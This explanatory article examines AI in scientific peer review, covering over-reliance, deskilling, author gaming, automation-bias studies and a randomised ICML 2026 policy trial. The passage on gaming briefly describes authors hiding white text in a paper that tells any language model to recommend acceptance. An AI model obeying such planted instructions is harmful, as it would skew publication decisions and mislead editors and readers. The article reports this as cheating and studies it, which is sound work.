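# Unintended Consequences of AI in Peer Review: Over-reliance, Loss of Skill and Gaming by Authors

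## How does peer review work, and where has AI entered it?

In peer review, independent experts assess research before a journal or conference publishes it. It is the main quality control in science, and careers depend on it because universities and funders look at published papers when they hire, promote and award grants. Since late 2022, when ChatGPT made language models (programs that read and write text) available to anyone, authors have asked these models to criticise drafts, and reviewers have used them to understand papers and write reports. One large conference has added its own AI review to every paper it sent out for full review. The people who run and study peer review worry that reviewers may trust AI output they should question, that reviewers may lose the skill of judging papers or never acquire it, and that authors may begin to write for the model instead of for readers.

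### From submission to decision

At a journal, the author sends a manuscript to an editor, who can turn it down at once (desk rejection) or invite a few specialists to review it. Each reviewer reads the paper alone, writes a report on its strengths and faults, and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor weighs the reports and decides. Often the editor asks for changes, and the author revises the paper, answers the reviewers point by point, and resubmits it for another round. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, cite a typical lag of 9 to 18 months between submission and publication, depending on the field. They also report that agreement between journal reviewers of the same manuscript averages about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes human reviewing a noisy standard to compare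 AI against.

In computer science, by contrast, the leading conferences review full papers, and a place at one of them can count for more than a journal article. Each conference reviews its submissions all at once, on a fixed schedule. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a submission deadline of 28 January, let reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to read, and gave them from 12 February to 12 March to write their reviews. During the two weeks of discussion that followed, authors could answer the criticisms (the "rebuttal"), reviewers could respond, and authors could reply once more, each time within 5,000 characters.

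An area chair oversees the reviewers and, much like a journal editor, recruits them, monitors the quality of their reports, steers the discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and a handful of program chairs run the whole process. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs for 24,661 papers. The conference accepted 26.6% of the papers.

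Conference reviewers give scores as well as written comments. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference, asks reviewers to score soundness, presentation and contribution separately, say how confident they are, and give an overall rating. In 2024 and 2025 that rating could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. A paper typically gets three to five reviews, and reviewers may change their scores after the rebuttal. ICML 2026 had an average of about 14 papers per area chair, so the scores very likely carry a good deal of weight.

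Review scores are supposed to measure both correctness and significance, which ICLR separates in a post on its 2027 submission rules. Correctness means whether convincing evidence accompanies the main claims. This is mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work. Significance means whether the finding is new, unexpected and important, which the organisers call entirely subjective and a matter of a research community's collective taste. A reviewer short of time might want help with either, but a second person can at least check whether an answer about correctness is wrong.

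### Too many papers, too few experts

Reviewers are almost never paid, and at journals they are usually anonymous, so a careful report earns them neither money nor reputation. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe the result as a common-pool problem, in which everyone benefits from reviewing but each person has reason to leave it to others. According to figures they cite from Publons, a service that gives reviewers credit for their work, about 10% of reviewers write around half of all reviews. At five Elsevier journals, the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017.

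Junior researchers do much of the reviewing. Early-career researchers are more likely than senior ones to accept invitations to review, and Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, identifies graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors as the main workforce. Conferences can also make reviewing compulsory, as ICML does by requiring qualified authors to review other people's submissions. This "reciprocal" reviewing ties the number of reviewers to the number of authors, but it doesn't ensure that new reviewers are experienced. ICLR's organisers point out that a field that grows very fast has many more newcomers than experts, and that newcomers may not yet recognise common mistakes in experimental design.

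Conference submissions have grown very quickly. Kim and colleagues put ICML submissions at 6,538 in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, a rise of 277%. Over the same period, submissions to CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730. Verma reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 people to handle them. In its retrospective on that year's reviewing, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews per person. The only number at hand for ICLR 2027 is unofficial. Hiemstra (2026) put submissions at 60,000 and attached a screenshot in which another researcher wrote that this round had drawn more papers than all earlier ones combined. If the 60,000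 figure is right, submissions roughly tripled in a year, even though ICLR had just capped authors at 20 papers each and allowed only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors.

AI accounts for some of the growth in submissions, but the trend is older. ICLR's organisers say that much of the growth came before AI tools could contribute anything substantial to research. The change, they say, is that people who cannot verify a paper's claims can now generate something that looks like a paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes the result as an imbalance of capacity, because AI makes papers easier to write and revise while checking evidence remains laborious. The survey adds that easier production does not by itself prove that AI caused the rise in submissions. Whatever the cause,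 a reviewer with four papers, a month and no pay will be tempted by a tool that summarises a paper in a minute and drafts a plausible critique in two.

### Four ways in

AI has come into this process in four roles, and they differ in how much say the model has over a paper's fate.

AI intrudes least on peer review when it gives feedback to authors before they submit. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, built on its Gemini models, has done this for STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and for ICML and NeurIPS, two large machine learning conferences. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) extended the offer to ICLR 2027 authors for one week in September 2026. Only the authors see the comments. The response seems to have been warm. In a survey of ICML authors, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results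 said the tool had found significant gaps that took them more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said it had prompted new experiments. The respondents chose both to use the tool and to answer the survey, so their reports cannot show how often it was wrong or how the papers would have fared without it. Still, repairing a gap before submission helps the author and doesn't require reviewers to hand over any judgement.

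A model can also comment on a reviewer's draft, and the reviewer is free to ignore the comments. ICLR tried this in 2025 in a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews by Thakkar and colleagues. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and the revised reviews were longer and judged more informative by blinded assessors. An important difference from starting with the model's opinion is that the reviewers had to form their own first.

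Reviewers also use AI privately, by asking a chatbot for help. The model has no formal authority, since the reviewer signs the report and is responsible for it, but it may have supplied anything from a few commas to the whole verdict, and nobody else can easily tell which. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of major AI conferences and finds no consensus. NeurIPS 2025 prohibited language models for the core reviewing tasks, while ICLR 2026 permitted them for writing reviews. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who generate or edit any part of a review with AI to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Senior area chairs and program chairs may compare the original assessment with the review, and a substantial mismatch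 counts as misrepresentation. The policy suggests that reviewers consider skipping the LLM and submitting their original text directly.

Conferences give AI authority most openly when they commission an official AI review and place it beside the human ones. AAAI did this in 2026, adding one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls this the largest deployment to date. Human reviewers and chairs still made the decisions, but the AI review was part of the file that everyone involved could read.

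### How common is it?

For three of these roles, the organisers know exactly how much AI was used because they supplied it. Private use is harder to count. Researchers have tried running detection software over finished reviews and asking reviewers what they did, but the results of the two methods do not match very well.

Liang and colleagues published the first widely cited estimate of AI use in peer review in 2024. They analysed the language of a whole body of reviews without labelling individual ones. Their results suggested that language models could have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several major computer science conferences. The estimate is now dated and useful mainly as a starting point.

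ICLR publishes all its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so outsiders can check them for AI use. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports an analysis of the 2026 round by Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection. Pangram's software sorted each review into one of five categories: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Anyone with a detector can repeat the analysis on the following year's reviews, which ICLR scheduled for release on 5 November 2026.

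Such numbers are estimates because a detector infers where a text came from only by comparing patterns in its wording with those of known human and machine prose. Pangram checked its software on ICLR reviews from 2022, nearly all of them written before ChatGPT was released. The software labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 lightly edited. This is good evidence that the 21% does not consist of ordinary human reviews that were misclassified. It is much weaker evidence that the software can distinguish a reviewer's own opinions, heavily polished by a model, from opinions the model supplied. Pangram also scores whole papers, one passage at a time, and NeurIPS warns that a score of 100% there means substantive AI use in many parts of the text, not that a machine wrote all of it. ICLR's organisers, who ran two detectors on their 2026 reviews, called the accuracy of such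 systems "far from perfect" and left area chairs to judge the flagged reviews.

Surveys can ask about uses of AI that leave no trace in the text, but they depend on people being willing to disclose them. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), a survey of researchers in the physical sciences, found that 113 of 348 respondents, or 32%, had ever used AI tools to help with a review. Of the 113, 73 had used a model to improve the grammar and flow of a finished review and 46 to digest or summarise the article. Only six said they had uploaded a full article and asked for a report. In the same survey, 57% said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write the report on a paper of theirs. A broader survey of researchers, which Nature reported in late 2025 and Verma cites, found that more than half had used AI tools while reviewing.

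A trial at ICML 2026 allows a rare comparison between AI detection and self-reports. The conference assigned reviewers to one of two rules, which either banned language models or allowed them for understanding papers and polishing prose. Kim and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on the reviews and separately conducted an anonymous survey of reviewers and chairs, 1,486 of whom replied. Under the ban, 22.5% of the responding reviewers admitted to using a model, but Pangram classed only 52.2% of the reviews as human-written, leaving nearly half under some suspicion. Where some use was allowed, the gap was reversed, with 91.5% of responding reviewers reporting that they had used a model and Pangram still classing 37.0% of reviews as human-written.

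The two groups do not overlap perfectly, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. But the pattern makes sense. Reviewers under a ban have reason to keep quiet or skip the survey, so surveys probably undercount those who break the rule, and detectors may mistake some human writing for AI. Reviewers without a ban can speak freely, while detectors probably undercount those who consult AI, because someone who asks a chatbot to explain a proof and then writes the review by hand leaves nothing to detect. It seems safe to say that in machine learning, AI wrote roughly a fifth of reviews by late 2025, and that most reviewers who are allowed to use AI do. Outside computer science, the evidence is thinner and the rates look lower. None of these figures measures how often AI changed a reviewer's mind.

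### Over-reliance, deskilling and gaming

A hypothetical paper helps distinguish the three side effects. Suppose researchers train a neural network to predict river floods from satellite images and report that it is right 94% of the time. The paper reads well, but one sentence in the data section hints at a serious flaw. The test images show the same rivers in the same weeks as the training images, so the network may simply have memorised places that were already under water.

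Over-reliance means accepting AI output when one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. For example, a reviewer who knows about this kind of flaw gives the flood paper to a chatbot, which generates praise for the accuracy and a list of a few more comparisons to request. The list looks sensible, and the reviewer turns it into a review without reading the data section closely. Using the chatbot was not in itself the mistake, since following its advice would have been right if its output had identified the overlapping images.

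Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. After three years of starting from the model's list, the same reviewer gets the flood paper at a journal that forbids AI. They read every page but still miss the overlap because they have lost the habit of checking for it. One respondent to IOP Publishing's survey described the worry as "use it or lose it". A doctoral student who has never reviewed without a model has no such habit to lose. Failure to acquire a skill needs a separate name and separate evidence, and it may be the larger problem because so many reviewers are at the start of their careers.

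Authors game peer review when they raise an evaluation without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. In the flood paper example, they might run their draft through an AI reviewer, see a score of 5, and have a model rewrite the text until it scores 7, without changing the images, the overlap or the 94%. More crudely, they might hide a line of white text in the file telling any language model to recommend acceptance. The hidden line is plainly cheating, but the rewriting is harder to judge, since clear writing is a virtue and reviewers have always rewarded it. Wang and colleagues point out that a higher score for unchanged science shows only that the evaluator responds to presentation, and does not settle whether the authors manipulated it or just explained themselves better. Clearer text might even help readers of the flood paper notice the sentence about the images. Rewriting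 becomes gaming when it raises the score but leaves the evidence for the 94% as weak as before.

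## Why do people defer to automated advice when it is wrong?

The reviewer who turned a chatbot's list into a review of the flood paper showed automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where experimenters can compare a diagnosis with a known answer.

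### Following and overlooking

A person who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs. A reviewer would make the same kind of error by copying a chatbot's statement that a paper lacks a comparison when the comparison is in the appendix.

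An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. This happened with the flood paper, where the chatbot never mentioned the overlapping images. Omissions are probably harder to guard against, because the person has no claim to disagree with. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

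People make both errors partly to save effort. Checking a recommendation takes work, and when a system is usually right, checking usually finds nothing. A reviewer who has compared a model's summaries with 20 papers and found no mistakes has a fair reason to skip the comparison on the twenty-first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes people weighing this effort against the value of a right answer. They are more careful when writing an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet. People catch the fewest errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift, a pattern known as automation complacency.

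Improving a system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes this effect in software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. The software is meant to add a second check to the doctor's own, but the doctor may come to rely on it instead of checking, and this tendency grows stronger as the software becomes more accurate.

Saving effort explains only part of this deference. The same article describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that would expose the machine's mistake and still follow the machine. So a reviewer who has seen the chatbot's praise could read the flood paper's data section and miss the crucial sentence. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's influential 2010 review attributed automation bias to people treating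 automated suggestions as close to infallible.

### Anchoring and the weight of advice

Advice can also influence people who don't accept it. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number shifts people's later estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* suggests that a detector's report of "AI content: 87%" could anchor a teacher who has not yet read the essay. A reviewer may reject an AI score of 7 as too generous and still give a score one point higher than they would have without seeing it.

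The standard measure of this shift is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a reviewer gives a paper 4, sees an AI score of 7 and settles on 5. The reviewer moved one point out of a possible three, so the weight they gave the advice is (5 − 4) / (7 − 4), or one third. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. If the AI score had also been 4, the weight would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

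Moving halfway towards advice is often sensible, because averaging two estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each if they are independent and about equally good. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice. For advice from algorithms, they cite averages of about 45% in an experiment by Logg and colleagues and 54% among general practitioners assessing cancer risk. By these figures, the reviewer who moved from 4 to 5 gave the AI an ordinary amount of weight. The advice helped if the paper deserved a 6 but did harm if it deserved a 3.

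### Appropriate reliance

To tell help from harm, researchers need to know who was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed asking people for a decision, showing them the AI's answer and letting them decide again. Appropriate reliance then means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. There are four possible starting points:

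| Person's first judgement | AI advice | Error to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance, if the person switches to the AI's answer |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance, if the person keeps their own answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Shared error, which some researchers count as over-reliance |
| Right | Right | None, if the person keeps the answer |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out both cases in which the person and the AI already agree, because nobody can tell whether the advice made any difference. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts any final acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. The difference matters in peer review when, for example, a reviewer misses the overlapping images and asks a chatbot that misses them too. The reviewer then keeps the same wrong opinion. It seems reasonable to call this over-reliance if the chatbot's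 approval stopped the reviewer from making a check that would have exposed the flaw, but an experiment like Schemmer's would not count it.

Cases where people initially disagree with the advice show how often they adopt right advice after starting out wrong, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Good judgement requires high scores on both. Raees and Papangelis find that stated trust does not reveal whether reliance is appropriate, so asking people how much they trust the system cannot replace these measures.

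### Experts with a faulty adviser

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters had simulated the product, making the first 10 suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

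These numbers probably overstate the harm, because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading. Part of the gap therefore comes from radiologists losing the help of a correct suggestion. An adviser that gives ten correct answers before it starts to err 30% of the time is also unusually likely to mislead people. Still, the experiment shows that even very experienced specialists can give much worse answers when the advice is bad.

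Rosbach and colleagues tested a real AI system and found a smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the system's prediction. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. Of 560 assisted estimates, 38 (7%) had changed from right to wrong in line with an erroneous prediction, and 29 had changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one. On average, the AI still brought the estimates closer to the truth. In a 2012 review of medical studies, Goddard and colleagues found similar rates, 6% to 11%, of changes from right to wrong.

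The probability that an expert will follow bad advice must be higher than 7%, because that figure's denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. However, the experts never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same image. The evidence of anchoring is clearer. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. Poor predictions still influenced the final estimates, though less strongly.

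In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with excerpts from its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but they also gave up their own right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (about 35%) where the model was wrong.

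Most of those 17 mistakes involved citations that seemed to support the model's wrong answer. Physicians abandoned their right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported the wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing the answer, so some may have found a source convincing because they had already accepted the answer. Still, a passage about the right disease could easily pass for evidence of the right diagnosis. Explanations in general do not reliably reduce over-reliance. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance.

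People who know about the problem can still defer to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial cannot show whether training reduced the harm from wrong advice, only that substantial harm remained.

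### Experience and time pressure

Experience usually makes people less likely to defer to wrong advice, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each of these figures is based on only 30 readings. The mammography specialists did badly at every level of experience. The pathologists with more years of practice relied on the AI somewhat less.

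A larger experiment, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, 2025), suggests why expertise helps. It tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin diagnoses with AI assistance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the results, reports that explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu attributes this to experts being able to check an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. The physicians still deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

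The effect of time pressure is less certain. Neither Dratsch's nor Chanda's team varied it, and the Pakistani trial gave everyone 75 minutes. Rosbach and colleagues did vary it, by putting a ten-second countdown on half of the images. There were 19 harmful reversals out of 280 both with and without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's predictions overall when under time pressure. Other studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people in a hurry relied on automation less, so the result may depend on the task. A ten-second countdown is also very different from the pressure of having four papers to review in a month.

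### Ignoring good advice

People also reject algorithmic advice that would have helped them, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that this could limit the value of language models. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without access to a model. Access made no significant difference to their scores, even though the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have dismissed good suggestions, but others may have asked questions that did not elicit them.

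Schemmer and colleagues observed under-reliance more directly. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program. Among those who saw the advice without an explanation, people who started out wrong adopted right advice only 29.6% of the time, and people who started out right resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time. Participants therefore kept their first answer about 70% of the time whether the program was right or wrong, which suggests that they were mostly stubborn. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise bad advice. Chanda's physicians were much better at telling right advice from wrong, since they followed right advice almost twice as often.

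It is also unclear whether people defer to machines more than to human advisers. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants made decisions about teachers with the help of a numerical prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, and the civil servants in one study were less likely to. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to advice.

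Over-reliance and aversion tend to appear under different conditions. People rely on AI more when they lack expertise, especially as the task gets harder, and when they believe the system is better than they are. They discount its advice when they are confident in their own ability or think the system is inferior. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. Predictions for any particular profession are uncertain, however, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

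### The conditions of reviewing

Over-reliance should be worse in peer review, partly because reviewers rarely get quick feedback. A flaw in an accepted paper may come to light only years later, if at all, and nobody is likely to tell the reviewer whose chatbot missed it. Reviewers therefore have little chance to learn which kinds of error the model overlooks. The experiments by Chanda and Schemmer are realistic in this respect, since participants in both received no feedback during the main task on whether the advice had been right.

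Workload also encourages deference. The reasoning of Raees and Papangelis implies that busy, unpaid reviewers have little incentive to check the AI's advice. Personal accountability might counteract this. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites flight-simulator research in which being responsible for accuracy reduced automation bias but working in a crew did not. Having three reviewers on the same paper may likewise offer little protection if each assumes that the AI would have caught anything serious.

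Peer review lacks an agreed right answer, which can make reviewers less or more likely to defer to an AI. They may be reluctant to trust its judgement of a paper's significance, because significance is largely a matter of taste. But human reviewers agree so little with each other that an AI score of 7 will rarely look absurd, and it can still pull a reviewer's own score towards it. People also scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they like its conclusion, so a reviewer who already wants to reject a paper may accept a bad argument for doing so. The lack of a right answer makes over-reliance hard to study. Researchers can calculate how much weight a reviewer gives to an AI score, but they need a paper with a known flaw to show that the reviewer was wrong to change their score.

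Expertise should be the best defence against wrong advice. A specialist in satellite images would probably ask about overlapping dates regardless of the chatbot's answer. But many reviewers are graduate students, and even senior reviewers get papers outside their specialty, where they are closer to the medical students in Xu's experiment than to the physicians. Reviewers who know the subject can still weaken this defence if they consult the model before reading the paper.

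## Do reviewers let AI change their verdicts?

Nobody appears to have tested reviewers in live peer review the way medical researchers can test doctors, by showing them wrong advice and counting how often they change their diagnosis. The nearest equivalent is the trial at ICML 2026, in which Kim and colleagues randomly assigned whether each reviewer could use a language model. Scores were almost the same in both groups. Studies without random assignment have found AI-assisted reviews slightly more generous than others. The trial could have missed a fairly large effect, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

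### A ban against limited help

The trial compared two policies. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own prose, but not to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest points for the review or draft the review. The reviewer who turned a chatbot's list into a review of the flood paper would have broken both policies.

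ICML first asked authors and reviewers which policy they preferred, and the researchers randomised only the papers and reviewers that could be assigned to either policy. For 29.4% of main-track papers, authors insisted on the ban. About half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy.

To compare papers, the researchers randomly assigned the ban to 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy. Everyone who reviewed those papers had to follow the ban, while the other 15,191 papers could have reviewers under either policy. To compare reviewers, the researchers took people who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed AI, and randomly put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. At least one reviewer from each group reviewed 940 of the papers, so the researchers could compare verdicts on the same paper.

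| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Difference between reviews of the same paper (permissive minus ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not applicable |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chair's rating of the review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

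Reviews were 5.5–7% longer under the permissive policy, the only clear difference in both comparisons. Area chairs rated those reviews slightly higher in the comparison between papers, but not in the comparison between reviews of the same paper. Adjusting for length removed about half of the advantage found between papers. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text, so the area chairs may have been rewarding length.

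Each difference in the table is a policy effect, meaning the average effect of assigning reviewers to one rule rather than the other, whether or not they obey it. Conferences need to know this when choosing a rule, and on this evidence, the choice between these two makes very little difference to scores or decisions. Policy effects are a poor guide to how AI affects an individual review, because many reviewers did the same thing under both rules.

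### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Kim and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 500 reviews from each group of randomised reviewers. It classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, a gap of 12.8 percentage points. If those figures are right, the policy changed how only about one in eight reviews was written, and the other reviews would dilute any effect of AI on the group's average score.

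A rough calculation, which Kim and colleagues do not make, undoes the dilution by dividing the difference in scores by the difference in AI use:

effect on an AI-assisted review = 0.002 / 0.128 ≈ 0.02 points

The 95% interval for the score difference ran from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing both ends by 0.128 gives a range of roughly −0.5 to +0.55 points on the six-point scale. Half a point is large compared with the standard deviation of papers' average scores, which was about 0.7. A paper had nearly four reviews on average, so a half-point rise in one of them would lift its mean score by about an eighth of a point, which could matter to a borderline paper.

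The calculation assumes that the policy affected scores only by changing whether AI helped to write the review. This fails if, for example, a reviewer under the permissive policy asked a chatbot to explain the paper, liked the paper more as a result and then wrote the review by hand. The calculation also assumes that the ban didn't lead anyone to use AI who would otherwise have avoided it. Finally, it treats the 12.8-point gap as exact, although the gap comes from only 1,000 reviews and could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19 points. At 7 points, the range widens to about one point in either direction.

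Pangram quite likely understates how many reviewers changed their behaviour, because a detector that mislabels some reviews in both groups usually makes the groups look more alike than they are. If the true gap were 40 points, the range would narrow to about −0.17 to +0.18. In the anonymous survey that followed, the gap in reported use was 69 points (22.5% against 91.5%), which would narrow the range to a tenth of a point either way. But the survey counted any use, including correcting one paragraph, and probably missed some use under the ban.

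However narrow the range, it applies only to reviewers whose behaviour depended on the policy. Those who used a chatbot despite the ban may be the most dependent on it, but they would have used it under either policy, so the trial cannot measure how it affected their scores.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose one reviewer raises the flood paper from 2 to 4 because a chatbot praised it, and another lowers a good paper from 5 to 3 because the chatbot wrongly complained about a missing comparison. Both verdicts are worse, but the mean score is the same. Kim and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of papers' scores under the two policies and found no significant difference. That makes a strong general pull towards the middle of the scale unlikely, but the comparison would not detect a good paper and a bad one swapping scores.

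### What reviewers say they did

In the same survey, 36.5% of responding reviewers under the permissive policy reported at least one prohibited use. Some 24.2% had brainstormed feedback or questions with a model, 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% had asked it to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Even more (40.7%) had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. A substantial minority therefore consulted a model on questions that could easily affect a verdict. Those who thought they might have broken the policy often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what it allowed. One respondent admitted that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

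Even so, 83.7% of the reviewers who had used a model said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. About three quarters thought AI had improved their reviews. Only 11.1% felt less ownership of the result, 20.3% felt more, and the rest noticed no change.

These are self-reports, and there are good reasons to discount them. The researchers excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught breaking the ban, and 41% of respondents said they had won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Some answers also fit poorly with other evidence. Among users, 57.2% said AI had made them more confident in their evaluations, yet confidence ratings in the trial barely differed. And 76.3% said it had saved them time, but *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*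 (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which reviewers who used ChatGPT finished no sooner, because checking its output took up the time they had saved.

Even an honest report of careful checking is only limited reassurance, because a reviewer who checks every item on a chatbot's list can still miss a flaw that isn't on it.

### More generous reviews at ICLR

ICLR's public reviews also let outsiders compare the scores that reviewers give with and without AI. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) analysed all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated, using the detector GPTZero, that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted. They compared scores within each of the 3,357 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and two human ones. AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The gap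 was widest, at 0.45 points, for papers that another human reviewer had given the lowest possible score.

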